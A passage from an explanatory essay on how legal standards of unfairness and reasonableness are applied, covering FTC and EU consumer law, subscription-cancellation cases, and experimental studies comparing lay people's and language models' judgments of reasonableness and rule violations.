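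Adults wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model's prediction of how a six-year-old would understand the cartoon deserves less trust than its prediction of how a parent would. Judges face the same difficulty. Arbel recalls a contract case in which a judge had to decide, alone in her chambers, whether viewers of a Pepsi commercial aimed at teenagers would take it as a real offer of a fighter jet.

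Materiality is mostly a factual question. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with many claims about safety, cost and whether a product works. In other cases it may need evidence, such as a survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. It does not judge whether customers' preferences are sensible. If customers want turf grown in their own state, a false claim about its origin can be material even if turf from the next state is just as good.

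### How injury replaced morals

No dictionary definition of "unfair" would lead a reader to the test the FTC now applies. In 1914 Congress banned unfair methods of competition without listing them, because a complete list would have been an "endless task". In 1931 the Supreme Court observed that this ban could not be defined precisely and that courts would have to work out its meaning case by case. Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938.

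By 1964, when it issued a rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC had identified three factors for judging unfairness: whether a practice offended established public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury. The Supreme Court quoted this list with apparent approval in 1972. The list is fairly close to what people mean when they call a business unfair, but it left the agency a great deal of freedom. According to a paper the FTC published in 2003, the agency began in the 1970s to use its unfairness power against perceived violations of public policy, a misuse of that power that alarmed Congress.

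The FTC narrowed the test in a 1980 letter to two senators. It made consumer injury its main concern and said it would rely heavily on public policy only where the policy was widely shared and had a formal source, such as a statute or judicial decision. It also stopped treating immoral or unscrupulous conduct as an independent ground for finding a practice unfair. It had never relied on that ground alone, because truly unethical conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy too.

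Congress wrote the injury test into section 5 in 1994. According to govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC can declare a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC may still use public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision.

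A practice can meet this test even if customers fully understand it. The FTC restricted loan terms that let a lender collect part of a borrower's wages from the employer without first going to court. Challengers argued that the agency could act only if lenders had used deceit or coercion, or had failed to disclose something important. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule in 1985.

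The legal test also excludes much that people would call unfair. A gardener who always serves friends first is unfair in the everyday sense, but a customer who waits two extra days for a hedge trim has hardly suffered substantial injury. Hurt feelings do not ordinarily count as substantial injury either.

North Carolina's experience suggests why the FTC moved away from moral adjectives. Sawchak (2012) complained that courts applying the state's own unfairness law use a list of adjectives and usually cannot explain why conduct does or does not fit them. He recommended that they adopt the federal requirement that the injury not be reasonably avoidable. That would give judges something more definite to look for, but they would still need to use judgment. Yet thirty years after Congress adopted the injury test, Averitt (2024) wrote in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* that section 5 had long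 resisted attempts to define unfairness more precisely.

The table separates the parts of both tests. Several need more than one kind of answer.

| Part of the test | Kind of question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: what the seller conveys | Usage | Surveys, copy tests, a sense of how people read |
| Deception: whether that is false | Fact | Prices, product tests, company records |
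| Deception: whether the customer's reading is reasonable | Evaluation, informed by usage | Earlier decisions, the intended audience |
| Deception: whether it is material | Mostly fact | Customer behaviour, legal presumptions |
| Unfairness: whether the injury is substantial | Fact and evaluation | Amounts lost, number of people affected, earlier decisions |
| Unfairness: whether customers could reasonably avoid it | Fact and evaluation | Where customers get stuck, how much effort one may expect |
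| Unfairness: whether benefits outweigh it | Fact and evaluation | Measured benefits, a view of which ones count |

### The cancellation page in numbers

Suppose that 20,000 members open the garden firm's cancellation page in a year. Of these, 12,000 get through all five screens. The other 8,000 give up and pay an average of $30 more before they finally leave. The injury appears to be

8,000 × $30 = $240,000.

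The figures in this calculation are facts, but the firm may not know all of them. Its billing records show the $30 but not why people stopped partway through cancelling. Some may have remembered that the spring feed was due and decided to stay. To find out, the firm could give a random half of its members a one-screen cancellation page and compare how many leave. If half of the 8,000 would have stayed anyway, the injury falls to $120,000. Members may also have got some value from the lawn care they received for their $30.

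The FTC counts a small harm to a large number of people as potentially substantial, so a thirty-dollar loss could qualify if enough customers suffered it. An agent that knew only the ordinary meaning of "substantial" might have looked only at one customer's bill.

It is harder to decide whether members could reasonably have avoided the charge. The firm can point to the 12,000 who got through, and argue that the rest only had to press the smaller button five times. But the FTC has observed that people could in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product they buy. It brings most of its unfairness cases against sellers who unreasonably create or exploit an obstacle to free choice. The firm can tell from its records which screen stops people and how long the process takes. But neither those records nor asking a thousand people whether the page is annoying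 would settle how much trouble a business may fairly put in the way of someone who has already decided to leave.

The firm also claims two benefits. One screen warns 500 members that they are about to lose a treatment they have paid for, which saves them $40 each. Another offers a cheaper plan, which 1,000 members accept, saving $20 each. Each benefit is worth $20,000, for a total of $40,000, far less than $240,000. A single screen could probably provide both notices, so most of this benefit does not depend on having five screens.

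Lower prices would give the firm a better defence. Its own profit is not a benefit to consumers, but suppose it proves that the extra revenue lets it charge each of its 40,000 members $6 a year less. That adds $240,000 and brings the benefits to $280,000, more than the injury. The FTC accepts that lower prices can count in a seller's favour, but this discount exists only because 8,000 people are paying for a service they tried to leave. Like the Hand formula for negligence, the comparison depends on a choice of what to count. The statute does not specify whether a saving for some customers can justify a charge that others were trying to escape, and more accurate figures would not settle that question.

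On the original figures, the agent should treat the page as probably unfair and propose a shorter one. The page is less clearly deceptive, because a large button for staying does not by itself state anything false. However, a label such as "Continue" or a promise elsewhere on the website that leaving is easy might mislead people.

### Uber One and the law in late 2026

The FTC's case against Uber concerns both a promise to customers and an obstacle to cancelling. In December 2025 the agency, joined by 21 states and the District of Columbia, filed an amended complaint about Uber One, a paid membership. Mondaq's *FTC And State AGs Continue To Scrutinize Subscription Practices* summarises the allegations, which are not findings. Members allegedly had to take at least 12 actions across at least seven screens to cancel, and as many as 32 actions across 23 screens within 48 hours of their billing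 date. Uber also allegedly advertised that members could cancel "anytime", as Mondaq's *FTC Files Lawsuit To Stop Subscription Schemes (Podcast)* notes.

"Anytime" might be literally accurate, since a member could start working through the cancellation screens at any hour. Many readers would probably also take it as a promise that cancelling is easy, and a survey could show how many. If nearly everyone took it to mean only that there was no minimum term, the advertisement might not be deceptive on this point. The screens could still be unfair, because they would obstruct members just as much if Uber had never used the word in its advertising.

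In these cases the FTC also relies on a more specific statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It applies to online sellers who keep charging customers until they cancel, as the garden firm does. These sellers must disclose the terms clearly, obtain informed consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle an FTC case about enrolment in Prime and the difficulty of cancelling it.

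"Simple" is easier to apply than "unfair", and knowing how people use the word helps more with it. Few people would call 23 screens simple. Whether five screens are simple is less clear, and may depend on what the seller has good reason to ask.

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule requiring sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, which would have simplified the comparison. Under that rule, the garden firm's one click to join and five screens to leave would have been very hard to defend. A federal appeals court struck down this "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) explains that the court ruled largely on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the requirements were sound. In March 2026 the FTC asked the public whether to revive parts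 of the rule. That notice does not bind any business, and the agency would still have to propose and adopt a new rule.

The FTC still enforces Section 5 and ROSCA. In July 2026 it sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers. According to Mondaq's *FTC, California, And Utah Target Deceptive Billing And Health Data Sharing*, the complaint alleges that the cancel button appeared only after customers selected "add/remove items from order". A good sense of how people use words would help an agent spot that problem, because people who want to end a subscription would not expect to find the cancel button under that label. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) describe another suit, announced in October 2026, in which the FTC and several states accuse the restaurant-technology company Toast of making subscriptions hard to cancel.

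Local law can be stricter. *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that New York City has required since 1 October 2026 that subscriptions be as easy to cancel as to start. For members in the city, the agent can begin by comparing the one click needed to join with the five screens needed to cancel. Elsewhere it also has to check state subscription laws, and may still have to decide whether the page is simple enough and whether it is unfair.

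### The European test

The European Union also bans "unfair" commercial practices but defines them differently. Under its 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that one may reasonably expect from a trader, in keeping with honest market practice or good faith in that trade. The directive defines one evaluative standard using others, much as American contract law explains good faith by referring to fair dealing.

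The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under the preamble, courts must use their own judgment to determine the typical reaction rather than apply a statistical test, although a court that finds this difficult may order an opinion poll. Evidence that 18 percent of members misunderstood "Continue" could therefore carry less weight in Europe than in the United States. Like the FTC, the directive adjusts the standard for groups that are vulnerable, for example because of their age.

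European law deals with cancellation pages more directly. It separately bans aggressive practices, and one factor in identifying them is whether a trader puts onerous or disproportionate barriers in the way of a customer who wants to end a contract. The directive has no general requirement to weigh a practice's benefits to other consumers, so the garden firm's argument about lower prices would have no obvious place. A court would still have to judge whether five screens were disproportionate.

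The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time, in order to rush the customer into a decision. If a European firm's screen offered a discount that "ends in 60 seconds" and the same discount was still there the next day, an agent advising the firm could reject the countdown without assessing professional diligence or imagining an average consumer.

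## What people and language models judge to be reasonable

An agent can follow a list of banned practices without judging what is reasonable, but no such list covers the garden firm's turf. The agent could ask its language model whether nineteen days was "a reasonable time". The answer might reflect how English speakers use the word "reasonable". It might reflect lay judgment, which is what people without legal training would conclude about these nineteen days. Or it might reflect the law, under which the result depends on the sales code, the customs of the trade and the evidence.

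What most people judge to be reasonable can differ from what is reasonable in law. Suppose that seven people in ten would call nineteen days too long, mostly because they have never bought turf. A court that hears growers testify that three weeks is normal in April may well decide that the supplier delivered in time. The seven would have understood the word "reasonable" and used it correctly, but they would have been wrong about the law. A model that accurately predicted their answer would also have been wrong about the law.

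Lucien Baumgartner and Markus Kneer studied usage directly by examining how "reasonable" occurs in a corpus, and Arbel quotes their view that the lay and legal concepts may correspond considerably. Most experiments instead present people or models with a case or a quantity and ask for a verdict. These experiments measure lay judgment, so any conclusion about usage or law needs further argument.

### Between the average and the ideal

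Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested the descriptive and prescriptive theories of reasonableness on ordinary people. If people judge by what is common (the descriptive theory), their figures for a reasonable amount of something should cluster around their figures for the average amount. If they judge by what is good (the prescriptive theory), the figures should cluster around the ideal. Tobia suspected that people use both, so the reasonable amount should usually fall between the average and the ideal.

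He ran three online experiments. In the first, 48 people gave reasonable quantities for twenty everyday items, such as the calories a person eats in a day. To avoid choosing examples that suited his theory, he took the items from an earlier study of what people consider "normal", which had collected average and ideal figures. The second experiment put the same questions in a legal setting, and the third used thirteen quantities that matter in law.

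The results fitted the hybrid theory. Participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at seventeen weeks, the ideal at seven and the legally reasonable delay at ten. For returning a product with no stated warranty period, they put the average at four weeks, the ideal at six and the reasonable time at five. Across the items, the average and the ideal together predicted the reasonable figure better than either alone.

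The experiments are evidence of how people use the word "reasonable" as well as of what they judge to be reasonable. Someone who regularly used the word for amounts far worse than both the average and the ideal would seem not to understand it, so knowing the word may well include knowing that it usually applies to amounts between the two. But the figure of ten weeks is not part of knowing the word, because a person who thinks a defendant should wait at most six weeks has not misunderstood it.

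The averages were also only participants' guesses at the true averages. Few participants probably knew how long criminal trials take to begin, and someone who learned that the true average was thirty weeks might raise their figure for a reasonable delay. Unlike these participants, jurors hear evidence on such points.

Tobia also argues that courts *should* apply reasonableness as a hybrid standard. The survey results alone do not establish this, and he supports it with the history of the reasonable person and the range of legal fields the hybrid account fits. Tobia (2026) concludes in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that later evidence counts against two other accounts of the lay concept, one based on intuitive cost-benefit analysis and the other on a demanding moral criterion.

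### Common precautions and cheap ones

The evidence against cost-benefit analysis comes mainly from Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021). In the first of his four experiments, 99 people acted as mock jurors and read about accidents that a precaution might have prevented. He varied whether 90 percent or 10 percent of people take the precaution, and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. Participants decided whether the defendant was negligent and rated their confidence, and he combined the two answers into a 21-point score.

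Leaving out a common precaution scored 4.98 points higher than leaving out a rare one. Leaving out a precaution that was worth its cost scored only 1.1 points higher than leaving out one that was not, a difference that could have arisen by chance. Jaeger reports that in all four experiments, judgments depended on what other people do and not on whether the precaution was worth its cost.

"Never" is slightly too strong for the first experiment. Arbel calculates from the published figures that the data are compatible with a cost effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 2.6 points. The range for commonness starts higher, at about 3.4 points. So people may care somewhat about cost, but in these cases they cared more about custom. How much more depends partly on the cases, since the step from 10 percent to 90 percent is about as large as such a contrast can be.

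This lay judgment differs in emphasis from the law. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it, and the Hand formula leaves custom out. Jurors can therefore give weight to custom without making a legal mistake, though they may be making one if they ignore cost altogether. Jaeger thinks the lay view still matters because American courts leave the application of the standard largely to juries, so lay understanding largely determines what the standard means in practice.

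He also cites studies by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which lay participants often wanted to punish companies for doing an explicit cost-benefit analysis. If the garden agent files a memo showing that fencing the pits would cost more than the expected injuries, its decision not to fence them might pass Learned Hand's cost-benefit test for negligence, but the memo might still anger a jury.

In later experiments, Jaeger tested whether other people's conduct matters as an average or as something to aspire to. He found some support for both and suggests that which one people apply may depend on context. This is compatible with Tobia's hybrid account.

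### Imagining a reasonable person

Courts often tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's situation, which leaves open which of the defendant's traits that person should share. Many American courts let jurors take account of a physical disability or professional experience, but not necessarily of age, gender or cultural background. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg investigated which traits people include when nobody tells them which ones to consider.

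The researchers wrote eleven short cases. In one, Nadia's husband comes home drunk, threatens to kill her and starts hitting her, and she shoots him with a revolver he keeps under the bed. For each defendant, they listed fifteen features: five demographic ones (Nadia is 34), five dispositions (she is timid and collects vinyl records) and five actions. They asked 150 people to rate each feature on how relevant it was to the outcome, how much control the defendant had over it and how normal it was. Another 200 people, in four groups of fifty, judged the cases, and the researchers tested whether the ratings predicted those judgments.

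Participants gave the reasonable person 59 percent of the defendant's features. A different group, asked which features a reasonable person would not share with the defendant, picked only 6 percent, and 95 percent of those were actions. Participants tended to keep normal features, and each extra point on the seven-point normality scale multiplied the odds of keeping a feature by 3.7. Features that were abnormal and under the defendant's control tended to be excluded. Many features were neither kept nor excluded, and the researchers suggest that people imagine only as much of a reasonable person as the case requires.

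Participants disagreed about whether a juror *should* use a standard such as "a reasonable woman" or "a reasonable timid person". Average support for demographic standards was 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, but many participants were strongly in favour or strongly against, and hardly any were near the average. A model that reported 55 as the public's view would give the correct average but wrongly suggest that most people were lukewarm.

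The study measures whom people have in mind when they apply the standard. It does not show which features the law permits, and the researchers note that jurors' intuitions may not match courts' instructions. They also used only eleven cases, all of which they wrote by hand.

### Arbel's simulated trials

Arbel wanted to know whether language models have learned how lay people judge. Asking a model directly whether some conduct was negligent is a poor test, because the model may repeat the Hand formula from a textbook. Showing it two versions of a case side by side is not much better, because a model tends to give the answer the user seems to expect, and the difference between the versions reveals which answer that is.

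His solution depends on a model queried through a programming interface keeping no memory between sessions. He tells the model in one session that the precaution is common and in another that it is rare. Because neither session has access to the other, the model cannot adjust its answers to make a neat contrast. He repeats this over thousands of sessions and compares the average answers, as a medical trial compares patients who received a drug with those who did not. He counts a model as aligned with people if its answers move in the same direction as theirs when the facts change, even if the exact scores differ.

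He ran each experiment twice, once without a persona and once asking the model to play a particular person, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat. The February 2026 revision of his article reports roughly 10,000 simulated judgments from eight systems: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4-Fast, Mistral Medium, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Max and Kimi K2. He used seven of them in the negligence study.

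That study repeated Jaeger's first experiment. Six of the seven models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception.

The second study repeated an experiment on consent by Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether it earns points. Sommers's participants thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented *more* when the clerk lied about points. Arbel points out that legal doctrine suggests the opposite. On each measure, seven of the eight models' judgments differed between the two versions in the same direction as people's.

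The table gives the size of each effect, with personas. The negligence scores run to 21 and the consent scores from 1 to 7.

| Change in the case | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | +4.98 negligence | +9.71 negligence |
| Precaution worth its cost instead of not | +1.1 negligence (may be chance) | +4.41 negligence |
| Lie about points instead of the item: did he consent? | +1.04 | +0.35 |
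| Lie about points instead of the item: how much did it matter? | +0.85 | +1.40 |

Every effect ran in the same direction in the models as in people, but few were of similar size. The models roughly doubled the effect of custom, quadrupled the effect of cost and shrank the effect on consent to a third. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than how much it matters.

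Differences between people's and models' average ratings can even reverse a verdict. When the clerk lied about the points, people's average rating for consent was 4.72, slightly on the "yes" side of the midpoint, while the models' average was 2.42, well on the "no" side. The models reproduced the pattern that interested Sommers, but an agent that used them to predict whether people would think this customer had consented would have got the wrong answer.

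Without personas, the models resembled people less in how they treated cost. The effects of custom and cost were close, at 8.50 and 6.75 points. A garden agent would ordinarily consult its model without a persona, so it may get a view of negligence closer to a textbook's than to a juror's.

The third study concerned a company that promises "no fee" but charges $2.99 per payment under a clause in the fine print. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had asked lay people and legally trained people whether the customer consented, whether the fee was fair and whether a court would enforce it. All eight models rated enforceability highest, consent next and fairness lowest. Both groups of people gave the same order, so this result doesn't show that the models judge like lay people in particular. Overall, five models came closer to the lay ratings and three to those of the legally trained group, a split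 that chance could easily produce.

The models may also have learned the results of the human studies in training, since those studies were all published before the models appeared. Keeping sessions separate does not prevent this, and Arbel accepts that he cannot rule out all such leakage. Nor are thousands of sessions equivalent to a sample of thousands of people, because they come from only eight systems. They show precisely how those systems behave, but they are much weaker evidence that the next system will behave the same way.

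### Twenty-five quantities

Unlike Arbel, who studied how judgments change, Patel and colleagues studied the judgments themselves. They took Tobia's thirteen legal quantities, added twelve, and asked people and models about all 25. About half of the 500 human participants said what amounts were reasonable, and the rest said what amounts were ideal. The 26 models were each asked twenty times. They dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude versions from 3.5 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Llama 3.1 to 4, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Grok 3.

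Patel and colleagues conclude that the models do "fairly well". Yet the models' answers and people's answers had significantly different distributions on 23 of the 25 questions. Both can be true because the test is sensitive to any difference between distributions, including a difference in spread.

Suppose, for example, that people's answers about how much notice a landlord should give are spread evenly from 12 to 36 hours, while every model answers 24. Half of the people answer below 24 and none of the models do, so the two distributions are 50 percentage points apart at that point. The test would show a very significant difference even though the median answer is 24 hours in both groups.

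The result was similar for the time a business may take to accept a contract offer. A randomly chosen model answer was about as likely to be higher than a person's as lower, but the distributions still differed significantly, partly because the samples were large. With more than 200 people and about 500 model answers per question, a maximum gap of 17 percentage points was enough for significance.

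"Significant" therefore means that a difference is probably real, but not necessarily large. The difference was moderate on most questions, and these medians (the middle answers) come from the few where it was not.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
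| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Patel and colleagues write that no median is "wildly divergent", but that is hard to accept for immigrant detention, where the models' figure is nine times the human one. They did not decide in advance how close an answer must be to count as a match, and they concluded that the models match people "fairly well" partly by looking at graphs of the answers. That conclusion is fair for the traffic stop but generous for the clause that keeps a former employee out of work for an extra six months.

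They see signs in these figures that models favour governments and companies, but at least one figure has another possible explanation. Federal statute gives the government a 90-day "removal period" after a final order of removal and requires it to detain the person during that time. The models may have recalled this number. If so, their answer was further from lay judgment because it followed the statute, and the survey question was in fact about the "legally reasonable" quantity.

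People and models gave fairly similar answers when asked how many weeks police may track a suspect's car by GPS without a warrant, and both were probably wrong. The median answer was one week for people and two for the models. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car is a search, and police generally need a warrant for a search.

On many questions, the models also agreed with one another far more than people did. Nearly all of them gave 24 hours for a landlord's notice, $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park and 5 percent for safety spending. Patel and colleagues object that this treats a standard as if it were a rule. The models may again have picked up a real rule for landlords, since California, for instance, presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable. In a state without such a rule, the same answer would be falsely precise.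 On immigrant detention, however, the models' answers varied more than people's.

Overall, the models' answers resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates slightly more than those of other participants. The differences were small, and people's answers differed significantly between groups on only three of the 25 questions. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary and plan a larger survey that follows models over time. The newest models in their study and in Arbel's date from 2025, so the figures from either study may not hold for a model released in 2026.

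### A dictionary for reasonableness

Arbel proposes that courts, regulators, firms and litigants use simulated people as "a dictionary for reasonableness judgments". A judge would consult the simulation as a starting point and disclose the model, the prompt and the personas. Each side could then challenge the result with its own simulation. The judge could still reject the lay view, but would have to defend doing so as a choice of values rather than claim to report what reasonable people think.

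Legal standards often depend on the community's view, and when there is no jury, judges have to rely on their own intuition. Judges are an unusual group, and a federal appeals court conceded in a debt-collection case that they are "not necessarily good proxies" for the unsophisticated consumers whom the statute protects. Arbel also cites experiments in which people asked to apply the "reasonably prudent person" standard relied more on what they themselves would have done.

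Better evidence often takes too long or costs too much to collect. When the FTC reviewed its policy on "Made in USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. An imperfect simulation may be better than a survey that old, or than no evidence at all.

Arbel's dictionary would record verdicts rather than usage, and a majority can be wrong about a verdict, whereas speakers as a group can hardly be wrong about how they use a word. In the study of the hidden $2.99 fee, lay people were more likely than the legally trained group to think that the clause would bind the customer. A firm that consulted simulated customers might learn that they expected to lose in court and conclude that it could safely keep the fee, but their expectation would not be a defence for the firm.

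Some courts refuse such evidence on principle. English judges traditionally describe the reasonable person as "the man on the Clapham omnibus", an ordinary passenger on a London bus. In a 2014 judgment that Tobia discusses, Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court called this passenger a legal fiction and said it would be misconceived to bring in real passengers to testify about what they would have done. A court that takes this view is unlikely to accept testimony from passengers simulated by a language model.

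Arbel accepts much of this for standards he regards as normative by design, such as the Hand formula. He expects the dictionary to be most useful when a legal decision depends on what people actually believe, as when the FTC decides whether an advertisement is misleading. For negligence and other standards that mix fact and value, he would use it only for the factual part.

Predicting every jury's verdict correctly would not make a model a good judge. Suppose it predicts that jurors will excuse the garden firm for leaving its pits unfenced because no other firm uses fences. A real juror who learns that a fence costs very little can take that as a reason to change her mind, and can then persuade the other eleven. A verdict has authority partly because the jurors heard the evidence and had to answer one another. This is a strong objection to replacing juries with models, but a weaker objection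 to letting a judge consult a model when she would otherwise consult nobody.

The most serious difficulty for the advisory use comes from Arbel's own results. To show how a judge might use the dictionary, he imagines an opinion noting that, according to GPT-4, 68 percent of teenagers would take an advertisement as a real offer. That figure is an estimate of how many people hold a view, and his experiments suggest that models are unreliable on questions of degree. The number can decide a deception case, because misleading 10 or 15 percent of customers may be enough to break the law. Patel and colleagues found that models' responses tended to bunch around one answer on many questions, which could hide a minority of that size. A model might do better if asked directly how people would divide. That kind of prompt worked best for Engel and McAdams on the word "vehicle", but neither study of reasonableness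 tried it.

Simulated buyers could still help somewhat with the late turf. The agent could vary the facts across sessions, changing whether growers usually take one week or three and whether the supplier warned of the delay. If the usual delivery time changed the buyers' answers much more than the warning did, the agent would know to find out first how long growers usually take, but not whether nineteen days was too long.

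## Questions that are partly about words and partly about values

The trampoline and turf questions each involve both words and values, though so far the first has served as an example of a question about words and the second as an example of a question about values. Some legal philosophers think that applying even a word like "vehicle" requires a value judgment. Lawmakers sometimes turn a phrase like "a reasonable time" into a number, and courts sometimes disagree about whether a statute raises a question about words or about values.

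### A truck on a pedestal

In 1958 Hart used a rule against vehicles in a public park to argue that the words of a rule can settle most cases. People may argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, but the rule plainly bans ordinary cars, and seeing this takes no moral reasoning. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied with a harder example. Some townspeople want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, while others find it ugly and invoke the rule. Fuller thought it obvious that the rule allowed the truck, and he concluded that readers rely on a rule's purpose even where its words seem clear. By purpose he meant the good end that the rule serves, not whatever its makers had in mind, and finding that end takes a value judgment.

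The example does not quite prove that "vehicle" has values built into it. Anyone who denied that a working truck is a vehicle would be misusing English, but the townspeople disagree about whether the ban covers it. A defender of Fuller could answer that "vehicle" has a narrower sense on a park sign, roughly "something people drive in here". That may be true, but then the ban's purpose is only evidence of what the sign communicates, and a reader can use that evidence without sharing the values behind the purpose.

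Hart and Fuller both appealed to intuitions that a wider audience supposedly shares, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* observes. Researchers have since tested whether people do share them.

### Experiments on broken rules

In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) described a restaurant whose owner banned dogs after a customer's dog jumped, ran and barked. The owner wanted to spare other customers the nuisance. Each of 272 volunteers judged four of eight later cases in which a customer brought something into the restaurant. They said whether the customer had broken the rule and rated, from 1 to 7, whether what the customer brought was a dog and whether it bothered people.

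| What the customer brought | Said the rule was broken | Was it a dog? | Did it bother others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Dog so quiet that it passes for a toy | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

Volunteers were as sure that the guide dog was a dog as they were about any other animal, and they thought it bothered people no more than the quiet dog did. Yet 90 percent said the quiet dog's owner had broken the rule, and only 48 percent said the guide dog's owner had. Neither the word nor the rule's stated purpose explains that gap. Many people probably answered as they did because they thought a blind customer should be able to bring the dog in.

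Another study, with 200 volunteers, used four rules, including one against shoes in a house and one against vehicles in a park. People saw a violation 93 percent of the time when someone broke both the words and the purpose of a rule, and 4 percent of the time when someone did neither. They saw one 62 percent of the time when someone broke only the words (for instance, by wearing brand-new, clean shoes) and 22 percent of the time when someone defeated only the purpose (by walking in with muddy bare feet). Both the words and the purpose affected people's judgments, but the words mattered more. Respondents with legal training showed the same pattern. The park rule was the one exception, apparently because the test item was a toy car and most respondents did not think it was a car.

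How much a rule's purpose matters to people depends on what else the researchers ask. In another of their studies, with 364 people, those who did not have to make a moral judgment rated breaking only a rule's words and defeating only its purpose as about equally serious, at 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. When the researchers also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the score for breaking only the words was higher, at 4.58, while the score for defeating only the purpose was about the same, at 3.45. People's idea of a rule may include both its words and its purpose, or it may include only the words, with moral feelings influencing their answers unless they can express those feelings separately. Struchiner and colleagues say their results fit either account.

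In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues tested whether people care about what the lawmaker wanted or about what is right. They ran six experiments with 2,473 participants in all. In one, 127 law students in Ireland read about rules that had either a good purpose or an evil one. For example, a king set a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The students then rated whether someone had broken the rule. Their ratings rose by about two points out of seven when the person's action defeated a good purpose, but by only about a third of a point when it defeated an evil one, which could have been chance. The students gave weight to the lawmaker's aim only when they approved of it, which is closer to Fuller's idea of purpose than to a historian's.

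Even misconduct unrelated to the rule affected the scores. In one version of a restaurant case, a blind customer was mistreating a guide dog by keeping it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four scenarios of this kind, people who had broken only the words of a rule scored 4.37 if they were blameworthy in some such way and 2.60 if they were not. The mistreatment has no bearing on a rule about dogs in restaurants, so this looks more like a bias than a theory of interpretation.

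Time to think reduced the influence of morality on participants' judgments but did not remove it. Flanagan and colleagues made some participants answer within four seconds and made others wait at least fifteen seconds and explain their answers. When someone had broken only the wording of a rule, 52 percent of those who hurried saw a violation, compared with 67 percent of those who waited. When someone had defeated only the rule's purpose, the figures were 43 and 26 percent, respectively.

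These experiments show that values affect whether people think someone broke a rule, but they are much weaker evidence that values affect whether people think a word applies. Struchiner and colleagues also gave 24 borderline cases to three separate groups, who judged whether the person broke the rule, whether the rule's words applied, or whether the person was blameworthy. One case concerned a driver who dictates messages to his phone under a law against sending text messages at the wheel. Judgments about the rule correlated with judgments about the words (0.55) and about blame (0.61). Judgments about the words and about blame had a correlation of only 0.28, which could have been chance, although with so few cases a moderate link remains possible. People seem able to judge the word separately when asked.

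### Choosing what to ask a model

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, think that values enter even earlier, when someone frames the question. A word has no settled meaning apart from its context, and a person who queries a language model must decide how much context to supply. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court decided whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" an employee's sex protects gay and transgender workers. Justice Neil Gorsuch concluded that it does, based on the ordinary meaning of the words in 1964. Justice Samuel Alito, who also claimed to follow the text, replied that hardly anyone alive in 1964 would have understood it that way. Pruss and Allen suggest that the two justices disagreed about whether the attitudes of the time are part of the context, and they see no empirical way to settle that.

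They make a related complaint about Engel and McAdams's prompt, which they say only recreated the survey result that the researchers had used to choose it. They also point out that courts look for what a *reasonable* reader would understand, so someone has to decide which readers are reasonable.

Much of this is right, but it shows only that people must make choices before they can investigate usage, such as whether to study readers in 1964 or today, whether to show them the whole insurance policy, and whether to ask the public or the trade. Once they have made those choices, the share of those readers who would call a sunken trampoline "landscaping" does not depend on what anyone wants it to be. Health officials make a similar choice when they decide which disease to monitor, and the number of cases is still a fact. As for Engel and McAdams, adjusting an instrument on a known case is normal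 practice, provided that someone then tests it on new ones.

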